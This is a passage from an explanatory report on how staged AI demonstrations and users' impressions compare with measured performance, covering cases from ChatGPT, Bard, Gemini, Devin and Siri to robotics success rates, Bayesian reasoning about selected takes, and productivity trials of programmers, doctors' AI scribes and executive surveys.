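
Many of the people whose expectations Gartner was charting had formed them from a few demonstrations. The most influential was a working product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on a public website on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview". Anyone who signed up could type a question and get a fluent answer within seconds. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and OpenAI had trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong.

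A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. On the fifth day Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many of them looked right but were wrong. In January 2023 shares in the online publisher BuzzFeed more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's technology. The press was both excited and alarmed. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, searched *The Economist* and the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* for articles that mentioned ChatGPT up to May 2023. Of the 55 that touched on education, 27 emphasized how much the technology could do, 19 fear or existential risk, and 18 job losses. Two publications are a small sample, and she drew up the themes after reading the articles.

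ChatGPT differed from the demonstrations that followed because people could immediately test it on their own work. A lawyer could ask it about a case she knew well, notice the mistakes, and form some idea of its reliability. The results people shared were still selected, though. If a million users each try something that works one time in ten thousand, about a hundred will succeed, and everyone else sees those hundred screenshots. The product has also changed greatly. In 2022 ChatGPT often failed to multiply two large numbers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in 2026, reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

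### Five demonstrations that viewers could not try

In Google's advertisement for Bard, which appeared on February 6, 2023, a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope he could tell his nine-year-old about. Bard credited the telescope with a picture that a European telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reporters noticed the error two days later, and it took about $100 billion off Alphabet's value.

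Microsoft made similar mistakes that week, but its shares barely moved. On February 7 it demonstrated a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, which summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap. A few days later Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the summary against the report and found several wrong figures, including an operating margin that appeared nowhere in the document. The difference in investors' reactions suggests that those in Alphabet were worried mainly about its search business, which a good chatbot could damage, and took the telescope error as a sign that Google was behind. By mid-May Alphabet's shares were above their price before the error. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in 2024. By late 2025 Gemini had more than 650 million monthly users.

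OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in a live broadcast on March 14, 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, sketched a joke website in a notebook and sent GPT-4 a photograph of it. The model wrote code for the site, and when Brockman pasted it into a web page, the page worked, with buttons to reveal the punchlines. Brockman could not discard a bad take during a live broadcast, but he had chosen the task beforehand and could have practised it. Earlier in the broadcast, some of GPT-4's code had failed because another company had changed its software. He pasted in the error message and the model corrected the code. Viewers could not try the sketch experiment themselves for about six months, until OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers upload pictures. The leading chatbots now routinely turn sketches into simple working pages.

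On December 6, 2023, Google released a six-minute video of its new model, Gemini. A man draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and plays rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini appears to watch him and comment aloud in real time. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported the next day that Google's staff had given Gemini still pictures and typed prompts, and added the voices afterwards. In the video, the man makes the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors in turn and Gemini recognises what he is doing. In the actual test, described in a Google blog post, staff showed the model all three gestures together and hinted that it was a game.

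Google had said in the video's description that it cut the delays and shortened the answers, and Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, said the prompts and outputs were real. Even so, viewers had good reason to think that Gemini could follow live video, which the test did not show. Alphabet's shares rose about 5 percent the day after the release. By May 2025, about a year and a half after the video, anyone with a recent phone could point its camera at something and talk to Gemini about it, as the video had seemed to show.

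In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Its videos showed Devin planning a job, writing code, running it and fixing the errors. One video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job. The customer had asked for instructions for running a program on a rented server, which Devin did not supply, and some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Within weeks, investors valued Cognition at about $2 billion.

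Cognition had also reported that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of a sample of 570 real software problems from a test called SWE-bench, against 1.96 percent for the best earlier system working without help. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a research company, reported giving Devin 20 tasks of their own. It succeeded at three, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on the other three, and the researchers could not predict which tasks would work. By November 2025, Cognition reported that customers accepted 67 percent of the code changes Devin submitted, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Part of that rise may come from customers learning which jobs Devin does well and giving it those.

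On June 10, 2024, Apple showed a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, in a recorded video. In it, an Apple manager asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up the arrival time. The next day Apple's shares rose 7 percent to a record. That autumn Apple advertised the feature on television to sell the iPhone 16, but in March 2025 it announced a delay and withdrew the commercial. The blogger John Gruber, who has covered Apple for two decades, then pointed out that Apple had never shown the feature working to journalists, even with its own staff operating it. Some customers sued for false advertising.

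Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software division, said in June 2025 that Apple's 2024 video of a more personal Siri had shown real software that did not work reliably enough to release. By his account, Apple had the capability in 2024 but had not yet achieved the reliability it promised. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would help run the more personal Siri, which Apple said would arrive later that year.

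### Robots with published success rates

A company that publishes a success rate beside its demonstration video gives viewers a way to judge how typical the video is. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model for controlling robots. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which staff told a humanoid robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, and it walked to a table and picked up the can. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's success rates, which were 68.4 percent for picking things up from a table and 45.7 percent for picking them up from the floor. With a more dexterous pair of hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in in only 36 percent.

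Four months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced that DeepMind had released a successor. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model had a success rate of 93 percent at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while an earlier model had scored 0 on both tasks. A viewer who saw the earlier model fail to close the lid would have judged that model correctly, but the judgment would have been out of date within months.

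The most widely reported figure, 96 percent, came from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and put them into a sorting container in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands. A trial in a real factory is better evidence than a film made in a laboratory. However, DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

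More attempts give a more precise estimate of the robot's success rate. If it succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 percent to nearly 100. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range is roughly 95 to 97. The rate also depends on what counted as a success. If the robot gets each part right 96 percent of the time, it fills only about two in three ten-part containers without an error.

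An outside tester, rather than the company, can choose the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gives leading language models control of the same simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with a few practice runs first. The result also depends on how a model connects to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that tests what the company's models and others can do, found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a separate program trained to control the body. A viewer could not tell from a film of the robot which program had done the difficult part.

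### What one success proves

Suppose a company films ten attempts and publishes the best. If its system succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so the company has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good take. A viewer can therefore infer little from the film about how often the system succeeds.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, shows how poor the evidence from a demonstration film is. Call the system's success rate p. Suppose a viewer thinks every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before seeing the film, so her average estimate is 50 percent. If she sees one attempt picked at random and it succeeds, she should give more weight to higher values of p, because they make a success more likely. Her new estimate is the integral of p² divided by the integral of p,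 which is (1/3)/(1/2), or 67 percent.

If the film is the best of n attempts, the chance that it shows a success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is high for almost every value of p, so the success tells her less. The same calculation then gives an estimate of

(n + 3) / (2(n + 2)).

| Attempts behind the film | Chance that a 20 percent system yields a good take | Viewer's estimate after seeing a success |
|---|---|---|
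| 1 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 49% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 54% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

A viewer usually does not know n, the number of attempts. If she thinks the film is equally likely to show a single random attempt or the best of ten, she should estimate the robot's success rate at about 59 percent. These numbers depend on the starting belief, and someone who knew that most new robots fail at most tasks should start lower. They also account only for the selection of takes. The company chooses the task too, and a viewer cannot calculate how much harder her own tasks are.

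A failure in a demonstration selected from several attempts should lower a viewer's estimate of the system's success rate more than an ordinary failure would. If Google had asked Bard the telescope question ten times and used the best answer, a failure would have meant that all ten were wrong, and the viewer's estimate should have dropped to about 8 percent. More likely, nobody at Google noticed the mistake. In that case, the advertisement was evidence of poor checking and of how easily people miss a false statement in fluent prose.

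A viewer can infer far more from a count of successes and failures than from a film. Someone who starts with the same belief and sees k successes in n unselected attempts should estimate the chance of success at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Answer.AI recorded three clear successes in 20 tasks with Devin, which gives an estimate of about 18 percent for that sort of work. A manager can make the same kind of estimate for her own office by giving a system 20 typical jobs and recording every result.

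### Long tasks and error correction

Demonstrations are usually short, but the jobs people want done are often long. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). A viewer who watches it do five steps will see no mistakes about 77 percent of the time. Concluding from those five steps that the system can do the whole job is a version of the first-step fallacy that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus described.

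In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this argument to language models. A model writes an answer one piece of a word at a time, and he argued that if each piece has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. The arithmetic is right if the system never recovers from a mistake, but AI agents often do. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, as GPT-4 did in 2023 with Brockman's help. Developers have since trained models to check and revise their reasoning before they answer.

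Even imperfect correction makes a large difference. Suppose an agent notices 80 percent of its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8 percent, and the agent completes the 20-step job 79 percent of the time. If it notices only a fifth of its errors, it completes the job 44 percent of the time, not much better than with no correction. So two agents that look identical in a short film may perform very differently on a long job if one detects far more of its own mistakes.

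Agents in 2026 complete software jobs with hundreds of steps. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time and errors were never corrected, a 200-step job would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts, so people who used this compounding argument to dismiss agents altogether were wrong. The argument still applies where errors are hard to notice or impossible to undo. A test can show that a program crashes, but often nothing flags a wrong figure in a financial summary, and a robot cannot undo dropping a glass. Retrying also helps less if the system tends to repeat its mistake.

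### How people generalise from one answer

Most viewers who see a system do something form an impression of what else it could do, without calculating, much as they would with a new colleague. Fluent language encourages this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people are used to fluent language coming from a mind, so they perceive one behind the text, as ELIZA's users did with a far simpler program. They call this "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many systems make the problem worse by displaying their "reasoning" step by step, which leads users to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. They report no experiment of their own to support this, but other researchers have measured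 how people draw such inferences.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would lead to a revision and concentrated on those. According to the program's predictions, people revised their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one.

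The researchers then compared eight models to see how well their actual answers matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. Their score for each question was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on being right to doubt it. Somebody with weight α should use the model only when b is above α/(1 + α), so α = 1 describes a user who needs to be 50 percent confident and α = 99 a user who needs to be 99 percent confident. For users who needed 50 percent, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 against 0.466 for the lowest-scoring model. For users who needed 99 percent, GPT-4 scored worst of the eight, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best.

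A more capable model can serve cautious users worse if its successes lead them to trust it on tasks it cannot do. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get every answer right. She may reasonably give the second model all her mathematics, and if her questions are divided equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

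The finding about GPT-4 is weaker than this example, because the gap among cautious users was small and the study used a program's predictions of what people believed. The models are also from 2023. The problem will probably last, though, since a stronger system can still make mistakes where its successes have led people to trust it.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the explanation that people expect AI to find hard whatever humans find hard. On 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-3.5 model, solved 82 percent and the average person solved 67 percent. How hard a problem was for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it.

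Participants expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too. One group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and another 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do. They were paid for accuracy. For every ten percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Both reactions make sense when judging a person, but they mean that someone watching an AI demonstration will probably give too much weight to a spectacular success.

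In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, 34 percent of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15 percent when they presented it as an anonymous black box. This mistake made only a small difference to the results. With ten problems of each type, using the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 correct answers, compared with about 14.4 under the best policy. But participants made the mistake after 60 rounds of feedback, which is far more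 evidence than a demonstration provides.

### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Some tasks have no single right answer, such as deciding how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine small decisions of this kind for real money, such as how many of 100 tokens to share with a stranger. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in those decisions and one more, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the truth.

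In every decision the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices, so generous people expected a generous AI. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. The researchers repeated the study with 300 other people who predicted human choices. These participants leaned towards their own preferences about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate.

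He and colleagues describe the error with a simple model. Suppose the average person would choose A, a particular user would choose U, and the AI will in fact choose A + B, where B is its bias. The user expects it to choose

ρU + (1 − ρ)A + rB,

where ρ measures how far she projects herself onto the AI, and r how much of its bias she foresees. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. With illustrative numbers, suppose the average person shares 30 tokens, this user would share 10 and GPT-4o shares 50. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.25, she expects it to share 27.

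In this model, improving an AI can leave a user worse off. Suppose a user who guesses for herself is typically off by 1, and the AI is off by 2.1. She foresees only half of the AI's bias, so she thinks it is off by 1.05 and guesses for herself. If the AI improves and is off by 1.9, she thinks it is off by 0.95, lets it decide, and is off by 1.9 instead of 1. Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary use, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. But someone who watches an assistant book one sensible flight and then lets it plan a holiday may be underestimating its errors in the same way.

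### Wonder without confidence

People may want to use a system even if they do not think it is especially capable. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) quizzed participants on how AI works and measured how willing they were to use it. They mostly found that people who knew less were more willing. Among 234 students, those who scored lower on a 25-question quiz were more willing to let AI write their assignments, though the difference was modest, at about half a point on a five-point scale for a ten-question difference in score. Most people in four surveys predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

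In a study of 1,000 people, participants who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared it more, yet were more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues attribute this interest to a sense of magic. People who do not know how a program can write a love poem are awed when it does. In their final study, however, participants who knew more about AI were more interested than the others in using it for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities.

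These results are all correlations between knowledge and interest, because the researchers did not test whether teaching people about AI changed their interest. But if the explanation is right, a demonstration can sell a product without persuading anybody that it is reliable. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, suggests that companies stress the magic when they sell to less knowledgeable customers, but warns that these customers may overestimate what AI can do.

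### When people expect too little

Odd mistakes can make people underrate a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions with human-checked advice and gives highly useful answers to a large majority of them. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real failures. Half saw reasonable-looking mistakes, such as advice on where to install a child's car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless but stranger answers, as if Dewey had replied to the same question with advice on baby food. The strange answers lowered parents' expectations of Dewey by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of those who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Only 1.3 percent went on to use it, compared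 with 3.3 percent of the others, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complicated. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly. The average bid was 23 cents among those who had seen it fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. People may mind strange errors less when the errors follow an obvious pattern, as they did here.

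The bids also suggest that people expected too little of the tool. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. Participants who had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid 27 cents, as if they expected it to work 54 percent of the time. Those who had watched it succeed five times out of ten bid 21 cents, which implies 42 percent. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their skill or disliked the risk of losing money. Even so, the implied estimates of the two groups differed by only 12 percentage points, although the success rates they had watched differed by 40.

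## What workers and executives thought they gained, and what was measured, 2023 to 2026

People who use an AI system at work every day see far more of it than the audience of a demonstration. But they rarely do the same job both with and without it, so they judge their gain by guessing how long the work would otherwise have taken. A few researchers have measured the gain and asked the same people to estimate it. The estimates were often far off, and some were too low.

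### A trial with 16 programmers

The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saved time for 16 programmers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

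Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and a job took two hours on average.

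The researchers also asked outside experts to forecast the result and paid them more for closer guesses.

| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less time |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less time |
| The programmers, before the jobs | 24% less time |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less time |
| Measured result | 19% more time |

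The programmers were slower with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them almost as much time as they had expected. They were better at predicting which jobs would take longer. The correlation between the time they forecast for a job and the time it took was about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect.

The raw averages showed a bigger slowdown, of 34 percent, but the coin toss happened to give AI slightly harder jobs. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

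log T = α + β·A + δ·log F,

where T is the time a job took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the programmer's own forecast of the time without AI. Because the forecast came before the toss, it measures difficulty without being affected by the result. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.17. With only 246 jobs the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 39 percent more time.

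Becker and colleagues looked for flaws in the trial that could have caused the slowdown. Measuring time from the screen recordings gave about the same result as using the times the programmers reported. In 54 recordings of jobs where AI was not allowed, they found three cases of AI use. Programmers who already knew Cursor lost about as much time as newcomers. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but one person is too few to generalise from.

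The researchers thought several features of the setting probably contributed to the slowdown. It was larger on jobs that the programmers knew well, where AI had less to add. The projects were also large, and much of what a contributor needs to know about them was not written down. The researchers warned that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that the 16 programmers did not represent most software developers.

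### The follow-up, and why the slowdown is out of date

Programmers in the 2025 study that found a slowdown mostly used AI inside an editor, on models from early 2025, so the result does not describe present tools. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers have since moved to agents such as Claude Code, which can work across a whole project without constant direction.

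METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It paid 57 programmers to do more than 800 tasks, again choosing at random whether they could use AI. Ten of them had taken part in the original trial, and METR (2026) reports that these ten now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

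METR thinks these figures understate the gain, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI.

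Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts his total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20 percent. If he keeps three of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial covers only seven jobs. These take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the measured saving is about 7 percent.

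METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people who would otherwise have accepted the inconvenience. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one job had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably making experienced programmers faster by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

Refusing to work without AI shows that a programmer expects a large gain, but it does not prove there is one. In the original trial, 69 percent of the programmers kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down. Still, the models were much better by the follow-up, and the programmers who left their best tasks out of it had a specific reason.

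### When users guessed too low

In another trial, users underestimated the help they got. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment in which programmers hired through the freelance site Upwork wrote a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, finished in about 71 minutes on average, against 161 minutes for the others, a saving of 55.8 percent. Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35 percent. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, so they had no commercial reason to want a low estimate.

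The programmers who had done the task without Copilot also estimated a gain of 35 percent. Because users and non-users gave the same estimate, it may reflect the tool's reputation more than experience with it. In METR's 2025 trial, users estimated a gain of 20 percent after the work, but the measured effect was 19 percent more time. In the Copilot trial, users estimated 35 percent, and the measured effect was 56 percent less time.

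The difference between the two measured results is easier to explain, because writing a small web server from scratch is a standard exercise with many examples in the text that language models learn from. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on old, complicated code, which would account for much of the disagreement among studies. They note that nobody has yet designed a study to test this.

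*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews field experiments in which programmers with Copilot submitted 13 to 22 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes) a week at Microsoft and about 8 percent more at Accenture. These counts are an imperfect measure because a programmer can split the same work into more pull requests, and they leave out the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. Michels and colleagues cite records from software teams in which review time rose by 441 percent.

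Most research on programmers' productivity does not measure output. Researchers most often rely on surveys of how satisfied programmers are, according to a review cited in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how Microsoft introduced coding agents to its own staff. Judging by the two trials, such surveys may be a poor guide to whether a tool saves time.

### Doctors and their notes

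Doctors spend a lot of time writing up their visits, and many now use AI scribes, programs that listen to the conversation and draft the note. Medical record systems log how long doctors spend on each note, so researchers can compare doctors' beliefs about that time with the logged time.

Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who had AI scribes. Of these, 86.5 percent thought their documentation time had fallen, but their logged time was no more likely to have fallen than that of the others. On average, the scribes saved a modest amount of time. For every ten percentage points by which a physician's use of the scribe rose, documentation time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour, so a physician who went from never using it to using it for half of her visits would save about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day.

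Microsoft advertised that its AI scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per visit. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, those given DAX spent 1.7 percent less time in notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Those given a rival scribe, Nabla, spent 9.5 percent less. Microsoft's figure may have covered more than note-writing, so it is not strictly comparable with the trial's results. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, and some never used them, but the trial's averages included all visits, so regular users may have gained more.

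Other studies have found savings of about a minute per patient. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that emergency physicians spent 73 seconds less documenting each patient's visit when they used an AI scribe, a reduction of 28 percent. Using it for every patient in a 20-patient shift would save about 24 minutes.

Time saved on notes does not always shorten the working day. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used a scribe with 478 similar clinicians who did not. The users spent less time on notes for each appointment, but their appointments were just as long, they did as much documentation after hours, and they saw no more patients. In the simulated visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell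 from 36 to 11 percent of the visit. The visits were slightly shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* provides one of the clearest contrasts between perceived and measured gains. Most clinicians in the pilot said the scribe saved them hours of record-keeping a week outside clinic time. In the logs, heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered somewhat different people and kinds of work, so the gap is only approximate. The clinicians also felt that writing notes had become less of a burden, which may be true even if they saved little time, but their burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

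### Why people misjudge their own gain

People easily forget the time they spend checking AI output. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of its code, and all said they had to modify some of it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code himself. In the recordings the researchers labelled in detail, programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4 percent waiting for it. On a job that took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, that would come to about 15 minutes, spread out in small pieces.

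Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to this burden of checking and fixing. Becker and colleagues seem right to be more cautious. They list unreliable output as one of five likely causes and say they had too little data to separate them.

People can also mistake lower effort for speed. One programmer in the trial said that using AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have kept using Cursor only because they overestimated how much it sped them up. A programmer who takes 70 minutes instead of 60 but is less tired may have made a sensible trade, though an employer who bought the tool to get more work done in a day may disagree.

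AI also changes what people choose to do. Someone who can produce a chart in five minutes makes charts she would otherwise not have bothered with. She may later count the time those charts would have taken by hand as time saved, even though she would not have made them.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the person, without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

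Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on research that AI does not speed up. In the other ten hours she uses AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But without AI she would have spent those ten hours on more research. If the dashboards are worth twice as much as ten hours of research, her week is worth 50 hours of research instead of 40, or 1.25 times as much.

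Even the lower estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and it judged that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in METR's first trial were losing time with it. The two groups had different jobs, so both results could be right, but nobody can check what the respondents remembered.

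METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for the usual overestimate, but says they may have corrected too much or have jobs that AI helps less.

The same uncertainty affects larger surveys. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union in March 2025. Of those who used AI, 79 percent said it had improved their productivity, but only 29 percent said it had increased what was expected of them at work. This could mean that the gains were small, since a manager whose staff had become much faster would probably ask for more, but managers may not have known that their staff were using AI. In the EU countries, 65 percent of respondents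 used generative AI, while only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI.

### What executives reported

Executives decide how much a company spends on AI, so their beliefs affect investment more than programmers' beliefs do. Their survey answers depend heavily on whether the question is about their own working week or their company's results.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest careful survey of company results, conducted by economists at central banks and universities. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions, including how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent.

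Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, which gave an average gain of 0.29 percent. For the next three years, the executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent. That average comes from the 25 percent who expected a small gain and the 12 percent who expected a large one, while 60 percent expected no effect at their own firm.

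Yotzov and colleagues defend these forecasts by showing that executives in the same panels usually predict their own firms' sales and employment well. In one comparison, though, firms that forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than others grew only about five points faster. Forecasting the effect of a new technology is also harder than forecasting next year's sales, and nobody can yet check how well executives do it.

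Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found a gap between two answers from the same people. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. They asked by what percentage AI had changed output per worker, and also by what percentage it had changed revenue and employment. The last two answers imply a productivity gain of their own:

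implied gain = growth in revenue from AI − growth in employment from AI.

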